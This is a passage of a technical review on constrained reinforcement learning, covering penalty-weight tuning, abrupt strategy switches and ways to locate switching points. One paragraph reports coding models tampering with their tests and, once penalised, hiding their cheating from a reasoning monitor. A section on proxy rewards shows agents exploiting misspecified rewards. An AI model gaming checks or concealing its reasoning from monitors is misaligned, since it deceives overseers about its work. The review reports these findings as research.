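That ratio comes from three reference implementations examined in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (Baelde, 2026). Their default step sizes for λ were nominally 117 to 167 times those for the policy. A large step corrects violations quickly, but convergence proofs usually require λ to change more slowly than the policy. In the method of Tessler and colleagues, for example, λ must become ever slower relative to the policy. Training is then guaranteed to settle on a policy within the budget, provided that every local minimum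 of the cost is within the budget. Such proofs generally also require the policy's response to vary smoothly with λ, but the best route changes abruptly at λ = 15.

A changing environment can keep the oscillation going. Baelde shows that, in a linearised model, a large step-size ratio amplifies the response to regular changes in the constraint. Resonance can also arise if the policy learns from an estimated cost while λ responds to the measured cost. Using the same estimate for both removes this resonance, but any bias in the estimate then shifts the cost away from the budget.

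### Damping the penalty weight

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrowed a remedy from control engineering. The usual update makes λ a running total of past violations, so it responds late. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control adds two terms. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) writes a version of the rule as

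λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost).

The proportional term reacts to a violation immediately, and the derivative term reacts while the cost is still rising. *SPPID* (2026) shows that, for equality constraints and continuous updates, the proportional term has the same effect as an extra penalty on the squared violation. For the robot, that penalty would curve the objective downwards in p and favour a single mixture. It would not help a robot that picks the best single route for each fixed λ, because the only possible costs are still 0.10 and 0.30.

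PID control reduces oscillation but doesn't guarantee that the final policy meets the budget. It also adds coefficients to tune, as *CSPO* (2026) notes. In a task with several constraints, *LOCU* (2026) found fairly stable behaviour only in a narrow range of coefficients. In Baelde's experiments, the proportional term suppressed most of the resonance, but mainly because λ hit its lower limit of zero. Most of the lost reward did not return.

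### Guarantees for the final policy

Regularised methods add an entropy bonus for the policy, and often a small pull on λ towards zero, so that the problem has a single solution and the updates settle there. Ding and colleagues analyse one such method and an "optimistic" method, which uses recent gradients to predict the next one. Lu and colleagues compare how many policy updates each method needs to bring the final policy's shortfall in reward and its constraint violation below ε.

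| Method | Updates, up to constants and logarithms | Effect of halving ε | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times as many | One constraint, and training must be able to start in every state |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | log(1/ε) | A fixed number more | As above, and the constants may be unbounded |
| Lu and colleagues, nested loops | 1/ε² | 4 times as many | Needs a nearly optimal policy for each λ |
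| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per change in λ | 1/ε^3.5 | About 11 times as many | Needs an accurate solution for the first λ |

These rates apply to problems with finitely many states and actions. Lu and colleagues extend the 1/ε^3.5 rate to policies built from suitable fixed features, but not to deep networks. The guarantee covers the delivery robot's overall accident rate, not the risk on each trip.

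Pulling λ toward zero also lets the cost settle above the budget. If each update subtracts αμλ, λ stops changing when the cost exceeds the budget by μλ. With μ = 0.001 and λ near 15, the robot's accident probability would settle at 0.215 instead of 0.20. Setting the budget to 0.185 would correct this, and Ding and colleagues show that a suitable safety margin can eliminate the final policy's violation.

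### Penalties that start before the limit

A learned λ may not rise until the policy has already broken the constraint. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, replace it with a penalty that grows as the cost approaches the budget. While the remaining budget d − C is at least 1/κ², the penalty is

−(1/κ) log(d − C),

where κ sets how sharply it rises. Beyond that point, the penalty continues as a straight line with slope κ, so that it never becomes infinite.

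With d = 0.20 and κ = 20, the robot's best mixture has an accident probability of 0.197 and a reward of 8.45. The 0.05 loss in reward equals 1/κ. There is only one best mixture and no λ to update, so this source of alternation disappears. With κ = 10, however, the penalty subtracts at most 10 per unit of risk, while going straight across instead of past the edge gains 15. The robot would take C every time and exceed its budget by half.

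Yang and colleagues prove that the best penalised value exceeds the best constrained reward by at most the number of constraints divided by κ, plus a term for their exploration bonus. The bound applies to the objective's value, so it holds for the robot at κ = 10 even though the policy breaks the budget. They also derive a lower bound on the improvement from each update and state that total violations during training are lower than with a learned λ.

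They trained four simulated robots to move under speed limits, with six seeds each. With the preemptive penalty, the average final cost and its entire 95% confidence interval were within the limit for all four robots. Its reward was the highest among the seven methods whose average cost met the limit. A standard method with a learned λ exceeded the limit on average in three of the four tasks. On HalfCheetah, where the limit was 450, the standard method's cost was 515 ± 294, compared with 432 ± 16 for the preemptive penalty.

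## What have experiments on trained agents shown?

Trained agents adopt different strategies at different safety settings, but most of the experiments below test too few settings to show whether the strategy changes abruptly or gradually. Some of the most striking changes come from varying something other than the safety setting, such as network size or training length.

### Telling a jump from a steep slope

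A finite experiment can show only that a change happens somewhere between two neighbouring settings, so the most useful test is to keep narrowing the gap between them. As the gap narrows, the difference in behaviour stays the same size if the strategy jumps, but eventually shrinks in proportion to the gap if the strategy changes smoothly.

The table illustrates this with the delivery robot. It gives the difference in how often the robot goes straight across (route C) between two penalty weights, equally far above and below the tie at λ = 15. The temperature τ is the strength of the robot's bonus for randomness.

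| Gap between the two weights | τ = 0 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 points | 100 points | 76 points |
| 0.2 | 100 points | 76 points | 10 points |
| 0.02 | 100 points | 10 points | 1 point |
| 0.002 | 100 points | 1 point | 0.1 points |

An engineer who tested only λ = 14 and λ = 16 could not tell a true jump from the slope at τ = 0.01.

The choice of measure can also mislead. At τ = 0.1, the robot's accident probability is 0.21 at λ = 14.9 and 0.19 at λ = 15.1. If the engineer records only whether it meets a limit of 0.20, this small change appears as a switch from fail to pass. Averaging, by contrast, can hide abrupt changes. If ten training runs each switch abruptly, but at different weights between 14 and 16, their average falls gradually. Plotting the runs separately makes the abrupt switches visible.

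Experiments with few random seeds can appear to show a switch in strategy where there is none, or miss a real one. Suppose a training run is equally likely to end in either of two strategies, regardless of the setting. With three runs at each of two settings, there is a 3% chance that all the runs at the first setting will end in one strategy and all the runs at the second will end in the other. If one run in five ends in a rare strategy, three runs will miss it about half the time.

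Two more checks help to identify the cause of a switch. The first is to train the agents for longer. If that moves the apparent switching point, the experiment may be measuring how fast agents learn at each setting. The second is to compare the total that the agent maximises at settings just before and just after the switch. If the agent switches because two strategies tie, these totals should be almost equal. If the total jumps, a strategy may have become available or unavailable, or the learner may have kept a worse strategy until that strategy stopped being a local optimum.

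### Two risk thresholds and a bridge

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to reach a goal beyond two lava pits. A narrow bridge between the pits leads straight to the goal, but the agent's movements are noisy, so it may fall in, which ends the episode. Going around both pits takes longer but avoids this risk.

A second network, the safety critic, estimates the discounted probability that each action will lead to a failure later. The agent chooses only among actions whose estimate does not exceed a threshold. If there are none, it takes the action with the lowest estimate.

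The agent went round the pits when the threshold was 0.05 and crossed between them when it was 0.20. Srinivasan and colleagues saw the same two behaviours across multiple trials, and concluded that the threshold lets a user control how much risk the agent takes.

The repeated trials suggest that each behaviour is reliable at its own threshold. They don't show what happens at the thresholds in between, so the change could come at 0.06 or at 0.19, or be spread across the whole range. Tessler and colleagues' Mars rover results also leave it unclear where the change happens.

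In theory, the change should be abrupt here because the threshold applies to each action, whereas the risk budget in a CMDP applies to the average over trips. An agent cannot meet a threshold of 0.10 by using the bridge on half its trips, because the critic either allows the step onto the bridge or rules it out. With an exact critic, the agent would be unable to use the bridge as soon as the threshold fell below the risk of the safest crossing, just as the delivery robot loses route C when it cannot randomise. In practice, the critic's estimates contain errors, so agents from different training runs could switch at different thresholds.

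### A sweep of five safety budgets

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, tested more values. A shield is a program that checks each action an agent proposes and substitutes a safe one if it cannot prove the proposed action safe. In one task, a train must stop before a fixed point on a track of unknown slope. The shield estimates the slope from noisy measurements and lets the train brake later as the estimate improves.

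The designer gives the shield a safety budget, which is the largest acceptable probability that its estimates are wrong. Feng and colleagues prove that the agent then stays safe with a probability of at least one minus that budget. A larger budget allows less conservative estimates, which make the shield more permissive. The safety budget resembles a risk budget, but it limits errors in the shield's estimates rather than accidents.

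The experiments tested five budgets in each of five task versions, with three seeds each. Each budget after the first was a hundredth of the one before. In the first task the budget covers all of training, and in the others it covers one episode. The crash counts are averages over the three runs.

| Task | Budgets | Return, from largest budget to smallest | Crashes during training |
|---|---|---|---|
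| Train on one hill | 1 to 10⁻⁸ | 6.9, 6.8, 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 | None |
| Train on varied tracks, precise sensor | 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁹ | 9.4, 9.1, 9.3, 9.1, 9.3 | None |
| Train on varied tracks, noisy sensor | 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁹ | 10.2, 9.4, 9.4, 9.1, 8.6 | 124.0 at 0.1, 0.3 at 0.001, then none |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁹ | 4.4, 4.2, 4.6, 4.2, 4.1 | 0.3 at 0.1, then none |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁹ | 10.1, 8.9, 8.4, 6.6, 6.0 | None |

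The train with the noisy sensor looks like a case of sudden failure. Without any shield it crashed 94.3 times on average, so with a budget of 0.1 the shield seems to have given no protection. (This does not contradict the guarantee. Training lasted at least 4,000 episodes, and a budget of 0.1 per episode allows 400 crashes in that many.)

But the budget also fell a hundredfold between the two results. If crashes were proportional to the budget, 124 crashes per run at 0.1 would become 1.2 at 0.001, or 3.7 over three runs. The reported average of 0.3 corresponds to one crash in three runs. If crashes happen independently and 3.7 are expected, there would be one or none about 11% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with proportionality, though a slightly steeper relationship would fit better. The drop looks abrupt mainly because the tested budgets are so far apart.

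The size of the sensor noise helps explain why changing the budget hardly affects the other train tasks. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the margin the shield must add to each measurement is about 1.3σ for a budget of 0.1, 3.1σ for 0.001 and 6.0σ for 10⁻⁹. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 million makes the margin less than five times as large. With the precise sensor, σ is 0.001 metres per second squared, so the margin is negligible at every budget.

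With the noisy sensor, σ is 1 m/s². The shield already uses a limit of 2.5 m/s² on how much the slope can add to the train's acceleration. A single measurement with a margin of 1.3 will often tighten that limit, but one with a margin of 3.1 will tighten it much less often, so the budget makes a real difference to what the shield allows.

In the aircraft task, the return falls at every step without any crashes. The return is a poor guide to strategy, so this apparently gradual decline could hide an abrupt change. The agent could have switched from gentle to drastic manoeuvres between budgets of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷, where the return drops most, from 8.4 to 6.6.

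### Larger networks and misleading rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the agent's capability instead of a safety setting. They trained agents on a proxy reward, which only approximates what the designer wants, and scored them on the true reward. They built nine proxies across four simulated environments and varied the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

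For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as networks grew. For four of those five it fell suddenly, and the agent usually switched to a different kind of behaviour at the same point. In one task, a controlled car must join a busy road. The designer wants short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks merged the car into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road. The average speed rose because the other cars no longer had to make room, but the average journey took longer because the stopped car never finished its journey.

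In a simulated epidemic, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, when there were few visible signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but it had a political cost.

In one of the four sudden declines, the penalty for changing lanes was too small. Pan and colleagues kept this penalty fixed and varied only the size of the network, so the same penalty weight may work for one agent but fail for a more capable one. In another case, the proxy penalised acceleration too little, but the true reward did not fall as networks grew.

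These switches probably differ from the delivery robot's. Pan and colleagues report that the proxy reward, which the agents were maximising, rose rapidly at the point where the true reward dropped. At a tie between two strategies, the proxy reward would barely change. The rapid rise suggests that larger networks could find or represent a strategy that smaller ones could not, which is more like relaxing a constraint than crossing a tie.

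Network size also cannot vary continuously, and each size requires a new training run, so a "sudden" change means a large difference between neighbouring sizes tested. The change from merging to stopping is good evidence of two distinct strategies, but intermediate behaviour is possible, such as merging only into long gaps in traffic.

As a check, the researchers varied other aspects of capability. In an Atari game, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic task, letting the agent control its acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

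### Stages of training in a grid world

An agent can also change strategy during training while every setting stays fixed. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) studied this with a mouse that looks for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The mouse earns γ^(T−1) for reaching the cheese in T steps, so shorter routes earn more.

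The cheese is in the top-left corner except in a fraction u of episodes, when its position is random. Elliott and colleagues tried four values of u (0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7) and three discount factors (0.97, 0.98 and 0.99). They trained 14 or 15 networks for each of the 12 combinations with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. The policies fell into recognisable phases.

| Phase | What the mouse does |
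|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is |
| 2a | Takes a shortest path to the corner |
| 2b | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if possible |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese |

A typical run stayed in one phase for a long time, then moved quickly to another. Phase 2b can be hard to tell from success, because randomly placed cheese lies on a shortest path to the corner 29% of the time. With u = 0.6, a mouse in phase 2b would reach the cheese in about 57% of episodes.

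Phase 3 is optimal for every u above zero and every γ strictly between 0 and 1. The only tie is at u = 0, where the cheese is always in the corner and phases 2a, 2b and 3 are equally good. None of the 12 combinations is therefore near a point where the optimal policy switches. The changes in the experiment are changes in what the network has learned so far.

The settings affected when these changes happened. Elliott and colleagues found that the number of training steps before a run moved from phase 1 to phase 2b was close to

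−180 + 688u + 15.1/(1 − γ),

with an error of at most 9.1% for any run. This varies smoothly with both settings, yet it can produce what looks like a sharp switch. With u = 0.6, the formula gives about 740 steps for γ = 0.97 and 990 for γ = 0.98. An engineer who stopped every run after 850 steps would find that agents had left phase 1 at γ = 0.97 but not at γ = 0.98. The apparent switching point would be about 0.976. If training lasted 1,200 steps, it would move to about 0.984.

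The settings also changed which phases occurred. With γ = 0.99 and u = 0.6 or 0.7, runs went directly from phase 1 to phase 3. With γ = 0.98 and u = 0.7, only some runs skipped phase 2b. This suggests that the chance of skipping rises over a range of settings, but the grid is too coarse to show how wide that range is.

Detection also depends on a cutoff. A run counts as in a phase when its distance from that phase's policies is less than 15% of the largest possible distance. A run that passed near phase 2b without coming this close would count as skipping it. Elliott and colleagues found a range of cutoffs over which the timing of the changes differed only slightly.

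### The trade-off between regret and complexity

To explain the stages, Elliott and colleagues extend singular learning theory to reinforcement learning. Sumio Watanabe developed this theory for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter values produce the same behaviour.

The theory describes an idealised learner that keeps a probability distribution over all parameter values w instead of adjusting a single network. After n trajectories, the learner gives w a weight proportional to exp(−nG(w)), multiplied by its initial weight. Here G is the regret, the gap between the policy's expected return and the best possible one. (The learner uses an estimate of G from the trajectories.)

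A policy can receive a large share of the total weight because its regret is low or because a large region of parameter space around it performs almost as well. The learning coefficient ℓ measures the second advantage. Near a minimum of the regret, the volume of parameter space with regret within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^ℓ. With one parameter and a regret of w², this volume is the region where |w| < √ε, so it shrinks as ε^(1/2) and ℓ = 1/2. With a flatter regret of w⁴, ℓ = 1/4. When ℓ is smaller, the parameters need less precision, and the policy counts as simpler in the theory.

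The total weight near a minimum is roughly e^(−nG) × n^(−ℓ). Its negative logarithm is the free energy,

F = nG + ℓ log n,

and the learner favours the policy with the lowest F. Suppose policy 1 is simple but has higher regret, and policy 2 is complex but has lower regret. The complexity term can favour policy 1 at first, but n grows faster than log n, so regret eventually decides the matter. The two free energies are equal at a critical sample size n*, given by

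n*/log n* = (ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)/(G₁ − G₂).

If the coefficients are 28 and 126 and the regrets differ by 0.1, the right-hand side is 980 and n* is about 8,900 trajectories. In this simplified calculation, the odds go from 9 to 1 in favour of the simple policy to 9 to 1 against it within about 50 trajectories. The change is continuous, but it would look like a jump in checkpoints saved every 1,000 trajectories.

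Dividing F by log n gives ℓ + G × (n/log n), so each policy's value is a straight line in n/log n. The learner prefers the policy whose line is lowest, so regret and complexity trade off much as reward and cost do under a penalty. An intermediate policy is never preferred if its two neighbours' lines cross below its own, just as route B is not best at any penalty weight when the wind is strong.

The runs that skipped phase 2b had high values of both u and γ, which may explain why they skipped it. When u is high, a mouse in phase 2b often misses the cheese. When γ is high, the moves wasted in phase 1 matter little, so the mouse gains less by leaving phase 1 for phase 2b.

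### Measuring complexity

The theory predicts that ℓ rises when regret falls. To estimate ℓ, Elliott and colleagues moved a trained network's parameters randomly by small amounts and measured how much the regret increased. A larger increase means the parameters must be set more precisely, so ℓ is larger. They did this for 25 runs with u = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the combination that most often produced both transitions.

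| Phase | Average estimate of ℓ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 6 |
| 2b | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | 329 | 85 |

The estimates of ℓ rose rapidly at each transition as the regret fell, a pattern that Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". The overall size of the network's weights instead grew throughout training. During phase 3, the estimate gradually declined although the policy hardly changed, which suggests that the network was finding a simpler way to represent the same behaviour.

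Two checks suggest that ℓ is not just regret in another form. A statistical test on 23 runs rejected a straight-line relation between the two (p ≈ 0.0001). Elliott and colleagues also estimated ℓ using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where phases 2b and 3 both have zero regret. The estimate still often spiked or changed direction at the transition between these phases, although estimates from these episodes varied much more from run to run.

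The evidence is weaker for the theory's predictions about when transitions happen. For the same difference in ℓ, a larger gain from leaving phase 1 should bring the change sooner. Elliott and colleagues argue that a lower γ and a higher u both increase this gain. Runs with a lower γ did leave phase 1 for phase 2b sooner, but in the fitted formula a higher u delayed the change. The theory might still be right if u also affects ℓ, or if the network's step-by-step training differs from the idealised learner in this respect. How that training relates to the idealised learner is an open problem.

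The main theorem also assumes that no single trajectory can earn more than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds for the mouse because its moves always have the intended effect. It fails for many safety problems, where accidents happen by chance. At λ = 15, the delivery robot's best expected penalised return is 5.5, but a lucky trip straight across earns 10, so the theorem as stated does not cover the robot.

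### Changing the rewards of language models

Language models usually learn from several rewards at once. In Xu's theory, such a model behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of those rewards, with weights that depend on the text so far. A small change in one reward could then break a tie in the combined reward.

To test this, Xu trained three versions of a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. The training covered safety, human values and general tasks, and a separate reward model scored the answers in each category. The second version differed from the first only in that its safety reward model was slightly modified. The third used the same reward models as the first, but its training data left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Both changes greatly altered performance on safety and human-value benchmarks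 outside the training data.

Xu regards this as strong evidence that small changes in reward can shift a model's policy. The result does show that seemingly minor choices can matter, but it comes from only three models rather than a sweep. A reward model that changes slightly on average may change a lot on borderline prompts, and the third version left those prompts out. Xu also notes that random noise makes training runs differ. Training the first version several times would show how much of the difference comes from noise. Hwang and Hwang's gradual sweep of an exploration coefficient is better evidence on whether strategies change abruptly.

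Xu also reviews experiments in which OpenAI's o3-mini models learned to write code. When the reward checked only whether the code passed its tests, the models learned to tamper with the tests, and attempts to cheat rose to nearly 80% during training. Penalising models when a monitor detected cheating in their written reasoning led to more honest solutions, but the remaining cheating almost always escaped the monitor. Xu interprets this as an abrupt shift from open to hidden cheating, but acknowledges that the size of the change in reward is unknown. Comparing training with and without a penalty cannot show what would happen at intermediate penalty weights.

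Experiments on the mixture of training data have a similar problem. In one that Xu describes, removing a single dataset caused large changes across several tests. Xu calls this evidence only suggestive because removing a dataset may greatly change the combined reward.

Another experiment that Xu reviews, by Aggarwal and Welleck, comes closer to a sweep. Their models earn a reward of 1 for a correct answer and lose 0.0003 for each token by which the length of their reasoning differs from a target in the prompt, so a difference of 1,000 tokens reduces the reward by 0.3. The length of the reasoning followed the target closely over a range of values. The models also changed how they reasoned, answering directly when the target was short and checking and correcting their own work when it was long. A graph of length alone would show a smooth response but not this change of strategy.

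## How can a designer find switching points before deployment?

If a model is small enough to solve exactly, a designer can find every switching point in a range of penalty weights by comparing a few straight lines. With a trained system, testing each weight requires at least one full training run, so the designer has to choose carefully which weights to test and what to record.

### The crossing-point method

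A fixed policy's penalised value is a straight line in the penalty weight λ. The method uses this fact as follows.

1. Find the best policy at each end of the range.
2. Calculate the weight at which the two policies' lines cross.
3. Solve the problem at that weight. If no policy beats the two lines there, the crossing is a switching point. If one does, pair it with each of the two old policies and repeat from step 2 for both pairs.

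For the delivery robot, starting from λ = 0 and λ = 40, this takes five solves.

| Weight solved | Lines that cross there | Best value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 10 | Route C is best |
| 40 | None | 4 | Route A is best |
| 20 | C and A, at 4 | 5 | Route B is better |
| 15 | C and B, at 5.5 | 5.5 | Switching point |
| 30 | B and A, at 4 | 4 | Switching point |

One check at each crossing is enough because the best value is convex in λ. It never falls below either line, and it cannot rise above a line between two points where it touches that line. So if it touches both lines at the crossing, it follows one line up to the crossing and the other after it.

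An inexact solver can miss a policy that is only slightly better than the two that tie at the crossing. If the robot had another route with a reward of 5.51 and an accident probability of 0.05, that route would be best for λ between 29.8 and 30.2, but never by more than 0.01.

*Parametric Shortest Paths in a Linearly Interpolated Graph* (2026) uses the same recursion to find shortest paths, with a running time proportional to the number of paths that are best somewhere in the range. Luo and Pappas (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints*, apply a version called intersection search to a CMDP. In their problem, a transmitter reports on two changing processes over an unreliable channel, with a limit on how often it may send. Some estimation errors do more damage than others. The best sending frequency falls in steps as λ, the penalty on sending,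 rises.

| Penalty weight λ | Share of time slots used |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3.4 | 0.8185 |
| 3.4 to 5.2 | 0.6012 |
| 5.2 to 10 | 0.5758 |
| 10 to 13.4 | 0.3448 |
| 13.4 to 40 | 0.1724 |
| Above 40 | 0 |

With a limit of 0.4, only the switching point at λ = 10 matters, so the search keeps only the side of each crossing that contains it. The figures in the table imply that the search solves at about 15.1, 8.5 and 11.5 before reaching 10. These are the four iterations that Luo and Pappas report, whereas halving the interval each time took 17 iterations to come within 0.001 of the answer. In the table, the frequency falls by 4% at λ = 5.2 and by 40% at λ = 10, so a designer should note the size of each switch as well as its position.

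### Budgets and the number of switching points

Optimisation theorists call this kind of problem parametric linear programming. A penalty weight appears in the objective, while a risk budget appears on the right-hand side of a constraint. *Approximation Algorithms for Right-Hand-Side Parametric Linear Programming Problems* (2026) explains that a single solution can stay optimal over an interval when the parameter is in the objective. When the parameter is on the right-hand side, the solution usually keeps changing, so one records which variables are in use over each interval.

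For the robot, this means recording which two routes it mixes. The pair changes at budgets of 0, 0.10 and 0.30, which are the accident probabilities of the policies that the search over λ already finds. A robot that cannot randomise needs a separate search, because the search over λ cannot find a strategy like D.

A large problem may have too many switching points to list. *Two-phase algorithms for the parametric shortest path problem* (2010) cites Murty's result that the number of solution changes in a parametric linear program can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Even for shortest-path problems, which are MDPs without chance, Carstensen constructed networks of n nodes in which the best path changes n^Ω(log n) times, which grows faster than any fixed power of n. *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (2025) reports a matching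 upper bound and notes that the worst case occurs even in planar networks, which can be drawn without crossing lines. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) extends the result to planning problems with only two features, such as a reward and a cost.

Few of these switches can be large, however. An optimal agent's accident probability never rises with λ and stays between 0 and 1, so at most 20 switches can each lower it by 0.05 or more. The designer can therefore skip any interval whose two ends differ in accident probability by less than 0.05, though this may miss a change of route that leaves the probability almost the same.

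A designer who already has a policy may only want to know how far the settings can move before that policy stops being optimal. *An Inverse Method for Policy-Iteration Based Algorithms* (2009) writes the policy's value in each state as a linear expression in the parameters and derives conditions under which the policy stays optimal. Route B would stay optimal for λ between 15 and 30. Li and colleagues solve the problem once, then move along the Pareto front, checking at each step only the policies that differ from the current one in a single state.

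When the parameter describes the environment, value curves can cross more than once, so the crossing-point method may stop too early if the same policy is best at both ends of a range. A bound on how fast values change can rule out a switch in between. For example, with λ = 12 and wind that multiplies every accident probability by w = 1.8, B leads by 0.84. No route's value changes by more than 3.6 per unit of w, so B's lead can shrink by at most 7.2 per unit. B must therefore stay best while w is within 0.84/7.2, or about 0.12, of 1.8. A designer can show that the whole range contains no switch by covering it with such intervals.

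### Adaptive sweeps of trained agents

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robots with safety costs. They used 25 fixed penalty weights from 0.1 to 10, with ten seeds each. Including a comparison of learned weights, the experiments took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 core-hours, or about 23 core-hours per run.

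Neighbouring weights in this sweep differ by 21%, so it can locate a switch only to within that distance. Locating one to within 1% would take a grid of more than 460 weights. An adaptive sweep tests a few widely spaced weights, then repeatedly tests the middle of any interval across which behaviour changes. It would need only 11 weights to locate a single switch in the same range to within 1%, but it will miss a strategy that appears only between two neighbouring weights of the initial grid.

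Engineers often do something similar when they tune a penalty. Ramirez and colleagues describe a search for a penalty that leaves half of a network's parameters in use. The search took two runs to bracket the target and five more to reach it. If the robot's designer searched this way for an accident probability of 0.20, the search would close in on λ = 15 while the measured probability kept alternating between 0.10 and 0.30. A target that no weight can reach is a sign of a switching point.

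A designer can score a trained policy at any weight λ without retraining it, because its average reward R and average cost C give the line R − λC. The point where two policies' lines cross suggests which weight to test next. The lines also help identify failed training. If the policy trained at λ = 10 scores better at λ = 12 than the policy trained at λ = 12, the λ = 12 run missed a better strategy.

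A designer can also check the plot of reward against cost. For optimal agents that can randomise, the curve never gets steeper as cost rises. In Spoor and colleagues' task with a hopping robot, the curve is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. Unless smoothing distorted the curve, randomly choosing between a cautious policy and a fast one would earn more reward than the trained agents with the same intermediate cost.

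Averages can also hide a split between strategies. In ten runs of the simulated HalfCheetah, with a cost limit of 400 and a fixed weight chosen for that limit, the average cost was 284 and the standard deviation was 428. Three runs with costs near 930 and seven near zero would give almost the same figures. The average would then meet the limit, but an engineer who deployed the policy from one run at random would have a 30% chance of a cost more than twice the limit. For each run, the designer should record the share of trips on each route and the distribution of costs, as well as the average return.

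A designer needs 14 seeds at each weight to have a 95% chance of seeing a strategy that one in five runs ends with. Some runs should start from scratch, others from the policy trained at the next lower weight, and others from the policy trained at the next higher weight. If the last two groups end with different strategies, training has hysteresis in that range, and scoring both policies at the same weight shows which is better.

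### Finding dangerous starting states

Random tests are inefficient near an indifference point because the dangerous states may form a very narrow strip. A designer can search more efficiently by choosing two starting states from which the agent takes different routes, then testing the state halfway between them. The designer keeps whichever half still has end states that lead to different routes, and repeats the process.

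With a steering strength of k = 1, the earlier robot with a continuous policy approaches an obstacle 2 metres wide and crashes from a strip of starting positions about 13.5 mm wide. A designer who knows only that the robot passes on the left from one edge of the obstacle and on the right from the other can find the strip by repeatedly halving the interval between the edges. Eight halvings would leave an interval of 7.8 mm, which is too narrow to contain the strip, so at least one of the eight tests must end in a crash. With k = 2, the strip is only about 0.09 mm wide, but 15 tests are enough.

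With several state variables, the designer can repeat the search along different lines through the state space. Pokou studies how to reconstruct a policy from such queries when it has a threshold form, meaning that the action changes only once as one variable increases and the others stay fixed. Each search then finds the only boundary on its line. A standard condition for a threshold form is that the advantage of a higher action over a lower one grows with the state. Pokou's threshold theorem also assumes the reverse inequality, which the usual result does not need. Assuming both would make the advantage constant, so the best action would never change along the line. Where no such condition holds, a line may cross several boundaries, so the designer should first test widely spaced states along it.

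If the agent's movements are noisy, the designer needs to repeat each test, because a single trip may not show which route the agent usually takes.

### Choosing a setting with a margin

A setting needs to stay away from a tie between strategies under all the conditions the agent is likely to meet. When wind multiplies every accident probability by w, the robot takes route B as long as λw is between 15 and 30. If w can range from 0.8 to 1.5, any λ between 18.75 and 20 keeps the robot on B.

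If w can fall to 0.7, no weight works for the whole range. Avoiding route C in light wind requires λ above 21.4, but keeping B in strong wind requires λ below 20, so the designer has to accept one of the switches. With λ = 22, the robot takes the safe route A when w exceeds 1.36 but never goes straight across.

Errors in the model cannot change which route ranks first if the action gap is more than twice the largest error in any route's value. At λ = 20, B leads by 1, so each route's value may be wrong by up to 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points in its accident probability. At λ = 16, B leads C by only 0.2, and the permitted error is about 0.6 points. A designer would need about 21,500 simulated trips to estimate C's accident probability that precisely, at two standard errors, compared with about 1,300 at λ = 20.

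Estimates of switching points also have error. If the rewards are known and the designer simulates 1,000 trips on each of routes B and C, the estimated difference in accident probability will be about 0.20 ± 0.035. The two routes could then tie anywhere from λ = 12.8 to 18.1. A designer who wants route B should treat that whole interval as unsafe.

When a designer can't tell from the estimates which of two strategies scores higher, the safer one is usually the better choice. At λ = 14.9, choosing B over C loses only 0.02 of penalised value and cuts accidents by two thirds. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar rule to eight penalty weights. It rules out weights whose return is clearly below the return without a penalty, judged by a band of two standard errors, and picks the remaining weight with the fewest violations. Noisier estimates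 widen the band, so the rule may give up more return for safety than the designer intended.

Building such a preference into the agent moves the switching point but does not remove it. If the robot chose C only when C led B by at least 0.5, it would switch at λ = 12.5 instead of 15.

### A budget or a penalty weight?

The advantage of budgets is that the designer states the desired result and the algorithm finds the weights. But Roy and colleagues observe that with many constraints, the policies that satisfy all of them may form separate regions, and an agent learning in small steps can get stuck. To address this, they add a constraint that requires a minimum level of success at the main task.

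Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed penalty weights with a learned weight on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, brought the average within a percentage point of that target. The 14 smallest left it near 50%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. The learned weight reached the target with 15 of 20 step sizes, and accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a finer sweep might find a suitable fixed weight, so the result shows that the average changes steeply with the weight, but not necessarily that it jumps.

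Spoor and colleagues' results give budgets more qualified support. The researchers tested two cost limits in each of their eight tasks and averaged the results over ten seeds.

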